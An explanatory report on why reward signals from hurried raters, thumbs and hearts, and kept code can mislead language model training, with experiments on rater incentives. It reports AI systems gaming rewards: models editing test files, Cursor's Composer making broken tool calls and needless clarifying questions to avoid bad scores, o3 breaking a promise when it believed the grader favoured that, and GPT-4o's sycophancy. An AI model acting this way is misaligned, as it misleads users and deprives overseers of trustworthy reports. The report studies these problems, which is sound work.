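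The experiment does not show how much the time limits mattered, because nobody judged the outputs without a limit. The first reward model was trained on untimed judgments, and training with it still raised the approval of wrong answers by 24 points, about as much as training on Arena votes did. So giving raters more time may not be enough if the reward model makes mistakes of its own.

The results may also not apply to more capable models, since both were small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters. Training may improve a more capable model's accuracy more, because it can gain more approval by giving correct answers. But its remaining mistakes may also take longer to find, and a three-minute limit would then matter more than it did in 2024.

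### Why quick-to-see features gain weight

Training strengthens whatever raises the reward with the least change to the AI. In Xing's model, the attention multiplier β scales each difference in value before it affects raters' choices. β is much lower for a claim that raters would have to look up than for length or a confident tone.

Suppose a model can add a paragraph of detail to its answers. The detail is worth 0.3 to the user, and raters see this fully (β = 1). But the paragraph contains a false claim that makes the answer worse by 2, and raters with three minutes have a β of only 0.05 for such claims. The reward model learns a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1. Training therefore favours the paragraph, although it makes the answer worse by 1.7 overall.

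Training would stop rewarding the paragraph if β for false claims reached 0.15. At that level, raters comparing two answers that differed only in the false claim would pick the better one 57 percent of the time, up from 52.5 percent. In this example, a modest improvement in checking is therefore enough to reverse the direction of training, even if raters still miss most false claims. A modest decline could have the opposite effect in other cases.

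The effect also depends on how hard the developer trains the model. The paragraph's net advantage in reward is 0.2. If half of the original model's answers had such a paragraph, and the penalty for departing from that model has a strength of 1, training raises the share to 55 percent. If the developer cuts the penalty's strength to 0.1, the share rises to 88 percent. A bias that is hard to see in the votes can therefore become obvious in the trained model's answers. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone, because training keeps the changes that score well.

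### Length, format and confidence in reward models

People do favour some of these features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that annotators disproportionately choose longer answers. According to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a bias towards lists, emojis and bold type is common in both human annotations and strong preference models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures biases related to paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

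Longer answers may contain more useful information, so preferring them is not always a mistake. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness using school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They then checked how often five reward models scored each correct version above the wrong answer, which padding should not affect.

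Answer length made a difference in all five models. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had their usual lengths, but when the correct answer was padded, it usually scored that answer above the wrong one. Its apparent mathematical judgment was mostly a preference for length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

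The bias towards confidence was more consistent. Fein and colleagues added a phrase to some answers saying that the writer was not entirely sure. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the direct one higher than the hedged one. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. A hurried rater might make the same mistake, because a hedge is visible immediately but checking whether the doubt is justified takes time. But Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, so their results cannot show whether hurried raters caused either bias.

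Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to length, and removed it. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on a broader set of answers fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. A similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging.

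Other corrections do more harm. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias*, discarding all the training examples with a format bias substantially lowered a reward model's general performance, presumably because those examples also contained useful information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a bias toward one feature can make training favor another that tends to accompany it. For example, if a developer removes the reward for length, a model might gain more reward from using bold type.

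People do not always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the visitor preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. These pairs can test whether a reward model has learned more than a preference for length and formatting. They do not show which answer is accurate, because a visitor can prefer a short, plain answer that is wrong.

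Developers can correct for length because they can count words, and they can test for overconfidence by adding hedges to answers whose correctness they know. But they have no count of the false claims that raters missed, so a reward model could pass every test for length and format and still give too little weight to accuracy.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment could learn by trial and error what won approval, without information about who was judging them. More recent models can also act on what they believe about the person or system scoring their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

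The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the automatic grader favoured one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies followed the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the researchers could conclude that beliefs about the grader influenced behaviour more than beliefs about the leadership.

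One test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24 percent of the time when the preferences were the other way around. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points.

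Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The grader's influence clearly grew in two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed in the other two.

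If a hurried person graded its answers, a model like this might not need trial and error to learn which faults go unnoticed. Journalists have reported that some raters get three minutes and need not check facts rigorously, and the model could have read this. It might also take more care when it expected an expert to check its work. A developer who had experts review a sample of answers would then overestimate the quality of what ordinary raters see.

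Højmark and colleagues tested neither possibility. Their grader was automatic, and the documents described what it rewarded rather than how carefully it checked. The evidence of an increase is from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that other runs could differ. The results make it more plausible that a model would adapt to a hurried rater, but don't show that any model has.

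### When a short check is enough

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness, which for programs meant passing the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and these models' wrong outputs misled people far less often than those of models trained on approval. The reward that produced misleading programs also came from automatic tests, but it used only two easy ones. How much a check covers therefore matters, not just whether a person or a computer carries it out.

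A full set of tests works only if the model can't interfere with it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded solutions that passed the tests. Both learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much the models' beliefs about the grader affected one of their style choices. After the training, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33, and 15 in the other, up from 2. Automatic checks remove the problem of hurried raters, but developers still have to protect the checks and make sure they cover the whole task.

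Three minutes can be plenty for faults that are easy to see. In one task that Alba describes, someone had asked a chatbot for words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The chatbot listed 43 suggestions, and the last 42 were all "woke". Any rater would notice that within seconds, and training on such ratings should soon make the repetition rare. The first suggestion, "wagon", looks fine until the rater checks the letters and finds no n. That check takes only a moment, whereas checking a drug dose takes longer.

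## Clicks and habits of live users as a training reward

People who use an AI product for their own purposes know what they wanted from it and have no set time limit for judging its answers. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described the results of training models on these users' reactions. OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and Meta used the hearts people can give its chatbot's messages. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI, used what programmers did with the AI's code. This gives Cursor feedback from everyone who asks for code, since they all then keep, change or delete it, whereas few people ever leave a thumbs-up or a heart.

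### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

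OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published within days, explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

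A new signal can do this even if nobody lowers the weight on the old one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a candid one on the primary reward, and each of three changes to the training narrows that gap by 0.4 points. Flattery is 0.6 points behind after one change, 0.2 behind after two and 0.2 ahead after all three. If the original model flattered half the time and the penalty for departing from that model has a strength of 0.1, the trained model would flatter in fewer than 1 percent of its answers after one change, 12 percent after two and 88 percent after three. These invented numbers illustrate how each change could have looked beneficial on its own, as OpenAI says it did. The other changes included better use of memory from past chats and fresher data.

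OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in these tests, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on them whether or not its answers are better.

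OpenAI knows first-hand what it added to the training, what the tests showed and what the testers told it, but it is less sure what caused the shift. In its second account, it calls its view of the changes' combined effect an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much the signal contributed. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI describes thumbs as a regular part of its training in the first account.

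OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

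Meta ran a comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to "love" reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot give these by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but at Meta's scale that is plenty of data. Han and colleagues also chose hearts because their meaning is clear and they correlate with continued use. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-ups. Hearts may not cause people to return, since people who enjoy the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

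The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would get a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct answer that someone read and used but didn't react to got the same label as a useless one. Other developers risk the opposite error of mistaking silence for approval.

The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style, so they combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

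| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Helpfulness reward | Unsafe answers in a safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and by 28 percent with the larger one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats messages as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

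Han and colleagues describe the losses of helpfulness as 4 percent and 16 percent. These percentages mean little, because only the gaps between rewards matter in a Bradley-Terry model. The larger gap, 0.25, implies that the annotators behind the helpfulness reward would prefer the original model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The smaller gap implies about 52 percent.

The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long as before. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when nothing in the conversation called for it. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the model learned to say "bye" more often.

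However, the goodbyes explain little of the 28 percent gain. Even if every extra message with a "bye" received hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by only about 2 percent. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The gain was largest in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Who clicks, and when

Other published rates are also low. Chang and colleagues cite 1 to 3 percent. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 programmers using a coding chatbot inside Google gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations. The tone of their next message was clearly positive or negative on about 8 percent of turns, and about seven in eight of those messages were negative. A satisfied programmer can carry on working, but one who gets a bad answer has to complain to get a better one.

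Because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come mostly from people with strong reactions, their simple average can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the true quality, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). In a test with simulated feedback, the paper's proposed correction came within 4 to 13 points of the true quality, while the simple average was off by 25 to 43. The correction relied on prior knowledge of the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings.

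Suppose a share q of users are satisfied, and that satisfied users click with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability b. Among the clicks,

odds of a thumbs-up = q/(1 − q) × a/b

If 80 percent of users are satisfied but the dissatisfied are five times as likely to click, the odds that a click is a thumbs-up are 4 × 1/5, so only 44 percent of clicks are thumbs-ups. A developer can still use these clicks to compare two models if the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' click rates is the same for both, because the model that satisfies more users will still get the larger share of thumbs-ups.

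Comparing models by their clicks becomes unreliable when the answers affect who clicks. Suppose a second model satisfies only 75 percent of users, but its warmth makes the satisfied ones twice as likely to click as they were with the first. The odds that a click is a thumbs-up are then 3 × 2/5, so about 55 percent of its clicks are thumbs-ups and it appears to be the better model. Hearts may work this way, since users often give them in emotional conversations and at farewells.

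Ratings can also reward conversations that users might later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It used a classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users seemed to regret acting on the AI's advice or adopting its judgments. But it was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know they were wrong.

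These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also be weaker in the trained system. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick replies to 360 invented prompts, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged the worrying replies. That model was trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

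### Liking agreement or failing to check it

People may approve of a sycophantic answer because they don't notice that it is wrong, or because they like it. Making answers easier to check would help only in the first case.

The evidence for the first explanation comes mostly from factual questions. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) compared truthful replies to a user's misconception with well-written replies that agreed with it. People preferred the sycophantic reply in a non-negligible share of cases. A post of the same name adds that people found it harder to tell the two kinds of reply apart as the misconceptions became more challenging. Difficulty explains these choices better than vanity does, because the people judging had not stated the misconceptions themselves, although some may have believed them.

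On personal matters, people seem to like agreement for its own sake. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An AI that is easy to talk to also saves people effort, though here it was the effort of arguing rather than of checking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use the AI again.

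In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits. In a separate test with factual questions, this version was right 82 percent of the time after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for another answer, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the ordinary version.

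These policy questions have no agreed answer, so a failure to check facts is unlikely to explain the low ratings. But Naveed and Fain varied warmth and agreement together, so people may have objected to how the model disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. There also seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. People rated the two versions instructed to be sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time in other tests.

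Some agreement deserves approval because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A developer who penalised all agreement would therefore also discard good feedback.

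An experiment could test the two explanations by giving some people a verified answer before they rate the replies. If they still preferred the reply that agreed with them, lack of checking could not be the reason.

### Learning from the code that programmers keep

The main reinforcement learning for Cursor's coding model, Composer, takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes further training on real sessions, which avoids having to simulate the user. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests before releasing the next version. The cycle takes about five hours.

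In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often after this training, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the signals used for the reward, so they have the same weakness as thumbs in OpenAI's A/B test. The drop in latency doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and may have made users less dissatisfied.

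Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores during training. The first involved tool calls, the model's requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, a task with probability p of success is worth 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A discarded example is worth 0, so the model does better by breaking the call on every task it would probably fail. Cursor removed the incentive by counting broken calls as negative examples.

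In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But under this reward, asking never became the worse choice, however many questions the model had already asked. Cursor noticed the decline in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

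In both cases the model benefited from not producing evidence against itself, much as survey respondents avoid follow-up questions by answering "no" to a filter question. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users decide which answers go unjudged, whereas Composer had learned to influence this itself.

### Whether real users are hard to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier for a model that learns from real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to get something done are "less forgiving", and each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is plausible for faults that interrupt people's work, such as a program that crashes or a pointless question.

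Their own examples support it only weakly, though. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that users' complaints exposed the broken calls either. Cursor's staff also catch odd habits in simulated training by monitoring. *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions a model that began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

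Jackson and colleagues also reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Whether it does depends on how closely users look at the code. Suppose good edits always survive and users remove some of the faulty ones. Then

share of edits that survive = 1 − (share that are faulty × chance that the user removes a faulty edit)

If 20 percent of edits are faulty and users remove 30 percent of those, 94 percent of all edits survive. A relative rise of 2.28 percent would bring this to about 96 percent. The share of faulty edits could have fallen from 20 to 13 percent, or users could have removed only 19 percent of the faulty edits, perhaps because the faults had become harder to see. Dissatisfied messages would not show which had happened, since people don't complain about faults they haven't noticed.

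### Code that fewer people read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that used Cursor and later mainly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 percent of them. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

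This suggests that AI-written code survives about as well as other code, which Cursor could take as good news. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But people were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer left comments in about as many reviews as before but approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

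Somebody has to notice a fault before code is reversed, so a steady rate of reversals could mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was worse and fewer people were looking. Automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent, could also have caught what people missed. He and colleagues interpret the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects and maintenance problems. The figures cover review by a programmer's colleagues, but the programmer who asked for the code may have read it carefully before they did.

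AI-written code doesn't necessarily get less attention. Within the company, reviewers were about as likely to look at a pull request labelled as AI-written as at others by the same author in the same month, and they left slightly more comments on it. The volume of code seems to matter more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary pull requests, and the typical figure for AI-written ones was 8 points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests it came from a few prolific people. Among those running fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

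### How often people approve what agents ask to do

Coding agents also ask for permission before they run commands, and a developer could train on the answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate alone is not alarming. But an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

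Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline like the one in long questionnaires. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at risk.

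If ordinary users are like these testers, they would approve about 97 percent of safe commands and 86 percent of dangerous ones, so an approval would raise the odds that a command is safe by only about 12 percent. A refusal would be much more informative, raising the odds that the command is dangerous to about 4.5 times what they were. But refusals are rare, and a model trained to win approval would learn mostly from the approvals.

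People are more critical when an agent asks them about something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, although some of those rejections may only be requests for a small change. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues expect clearer feedback as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will respond less often but will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But a task that runs for hours also leaves more code to read, and the reviewers in He and colleagues' study commented on a smaller share of the code when they had twice as much to review.

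## Paying, checking and helping raters

A developer who suspects that raters are hurrying can pay them more, test their work or make careful reading easier. The developer can also correct the labels afterwards or have an AI judge instead.

### How far accuracy follows pay

Rational inattention predicts that people look harder when a right answer is worth more to them. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, by Caplin and Dean, shows how to test this without knowing in advance how much effort attention takes, and finds that in simple cases people adjust their attention as the theory predicts. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, by Dean and Neligh (2018), reports a longer series of tests. In one, 52 participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to decide whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer earned between 5 and 95 points,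 which raised their chance of winning $40. Participants had no time limit and could have counted the balls, but very few did. They also had to stay until everyone had finished, so hurrying saved effort but didn't let them leave sooner.

Accuracy rose from 67 percent when the reward was 5 points to 75 percent when it was 95. The general form of the theory requires only that people use what they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate as the reward rises. Eighty-one percent of participants showed no significant violation of either condition. Matějka and McKay's formula predicts a much larger effect. Here it makes the log odds of a right answer equal to the reward divided by κ, so a reward 19 times as large should multiply the log odds by 19. That would raise them from 0.71, which corresponds to 67 percent accuracy, to about 13.5 and nearly eliminate mistakes, but the observed 75 percent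 corresponds to log odds of only 1.1.

Some of this shortfall could come from averaging over people with different values of κ, but it also appeared within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons, each of one person's accuracy at two reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 of them and significantly faster in 8. Their 2023 published version reached the same conclusion. A tired user would therefore probably need far more than four times the reward to make up for a fourfold rise in κ. Extra pay had little effect on some participants because they were close to guessing at both the lowest and the highest reward, and little effect on others because they were almost always right even for 5 points.

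Another of the experiments shows that people decide how closely to look. Its 28 participants could take a sure 50 points or choose option B, which gave less than 50 if 49 balls were red and slightly more than 50 if 51 were. Counting was hardly worth the trouble, and when 51 balls were red they chose B only 28 percent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and those who counted also learned when B was best. With C available, participants overall chose B 56 percent of the time when 51 balls were red. If people always saw the screen equally well, adding C could not have made them choose B more often.

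*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) reanalysed these and similar experiments to test a rival theory, in which people have a fixed capacity for attention and always use all of it. If so, accuracy should stay the same whatever the reward. The data contradicted this in nine of eleven analyses, some of which overlapped. One exception came from an angle-judging task, so on some tasks people may have little extra attention to give in return for a higher reward.

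The theory also seems to describe experts better than beginners. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) studied millions of online chess moves, where time spent on one move leaves less for the rest. Skilled players divided their time about as well as the theory predicts, while weaker players spent too long on individual moves. Players also departed further from the theory when they had less time. A rater facing a deadline may therefore read less and also choose the wrong parts to read.

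### When a bonus works

Outside the laboratory, bonuses have had mixed results. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) investigated why, using four tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers were paid a base of 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar for good work, such as finding at least 75 percent of the spelling mistakes that other workers had found in an article.

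| Task | Extra quality per extra minute, without a bonus | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted spelling mistakes | 0.42 more mistakes found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of pictures | 0.17 more pairs judged correctly | More pairs judged correctly |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No clear link | No clear effect |

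The bonus helped on the tasks where workers who spent longer also did better. Workers already got 95 percent of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75 percent of the spoken words right, but listening more carefully may not have helped if they couldn't make out an accent. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a fixed rate before offering a bonus, to see whether workers who spend longer do better work. That link is only a correlation, and it could arise because better workers are also more patient.

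The size of the bonus also mattered. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect on proofreading, which may explain why Shaw and colleagues had earlier found almost no benefit from bonuses of 3 cents on top of 30. The pass mark mattered less, as long as workers could hope to reach it. Marks of 25 and 75 percent both seemed to help, but workers who had to find every mistake that others had found did not do clearly better than workers without a bonus.

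These results fit a simple calculation. Extra care is worthwhile to a worker if

bonus × increase in the chance of earning it > extra effort

Suppose a worker would want 40 cents for five more minutes of checking, and the bonus is a dollar. If checking raises the chance of earning the bonus from 30 to 80 percent, the worker gains 50 cents on average and should check. If the pass mark is so high that checking raises the chance only from 2 to 10 percent, the average gain is 8 cents and the worker should not check. The gain is also too small when the task exceeds the worker's ability or the worker is almost certain to pass anyway. A small gain from extra effort may be why the bonus in the emissions experiment, which only the top tenth could earn, had no meaningful effect.

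Ordinary pay can work like a bonus if workers fear that the client will reject poor work. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed some workers their basic payment for finding a single mistake, those workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than workers without the guarantee. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally improved proofreading about as much as the bonus did, perhaps because workers had more to lose from a rejection. But the client paid $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents under the bonus scheme.

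Even very large rewards can't supply a missing skill. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered students in Nairobi up to $1.30 or up to $130, more than a month's income, for solving problems that people often get wrong. One problem was to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when the disease is rare and the test gives some false alarms. The right answer is about 8 percent, but most people guess far higher. Students offered the larger reward took about 40 percent longer, but their accuracy clearly improved on only one of six tasks, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Error rates across the tasks still ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The larger reward seems to have made students question their first thought, but it didn't help them work out a probability.

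None of these experiments trained a model on the answers people gave. Under Xing's formula, the number of labels a developer needs falls with the square of the attention multiplier, which gives a rough idea of what the extra accuracy would be worth in training. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, the log odds of a right answer were about 1.55 times as high at the highest reward as at the lowest. Each answer at the highest reward was therefore worth about 2.4 answers at the lowest, but the reward was 19 times as large. A developer who had to raise pay that steeply would do better to buy more labels at the low rate, unless the problem was a difference that hurried raters don't notice at all.

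### Hidden test questions

A developer can base part of raters' pay on how they do on questions with known answers, hidden among the ordinary ones, instead of raising everyone's pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe. The developer sets a basic wage, a bonus and a pass mark. The rater decides how careful to be, weighing the effort against the chance of the bonus. The developer sees only the rater's answers, and estimates how careful the rater was from the answers to the hidden questions.

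It takes more than a few check questions to distinguish a careful rater from one who guesses. A rater who tosses a coin has a 25 percent chance of getting two out of two comparisons right, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. A careful rater who is right 90 percent of the time would get at least 16 right about 96 percent of the time.

Raters can adjust their effort to the test, however. In this example, a rater who eases off from 90 to 85 percent accuracy lowers the chance of the bonus from 96 to 83 percent. With 100 questions and the same pass mark of 80 percent, the chance falls only from 99.9 to 93 percent. The longer test measures accuracy better, but it also lets a careful rater ease off with less risk of losing the bonus. Liu and colleagues show that as the number of questions grows, raters' effort falls towards the pass mark. The company can set a higher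 mark, but raters will then stay close to that one, and luck will still decide some of the bonuses. The model assumes that raters dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for this uncertainty.

If raters' effort did not respond to the test, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. When it does respond, Liu and colleagues prove that with n questions the company's loss, compared with being able to see effort directly, shrinks roughly in proportion to

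1 / √(n log n)

Going from 10 questions to 100 therefore cuts the loss to a bit less than a quarter. They recommend using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred. If there are too few, raters may learn to recognise them.

They also recommend questions that have clear answers and look like the other questions. To find such questions, they had a reward model score pairs of answers and kept the pairs on which it was most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

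They then tested such questions on 90 raters, who chose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their basic payment. Half the raters got test questions that looked ordinary, and the other half got ones with an explicit instruction to pick a particular reply. Raters who passed the ordinary-looking questions were right on 92.2 percent of the other seven comparisons, and those who failed were right on 81.1 percent. The gap was smaller with explicit instructions, where raters who passed were right on 90.3 percent and those who failed on 83.3 percent.

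The hidden questions seemed somewhat better at identifying accurate raters, although the groups were small. The experiment doesn't show that the contract made anyone more careful, because every rater could earn the bonus. It also used two test questions rather than dozens, and the other seven comparisons had clear answers too.

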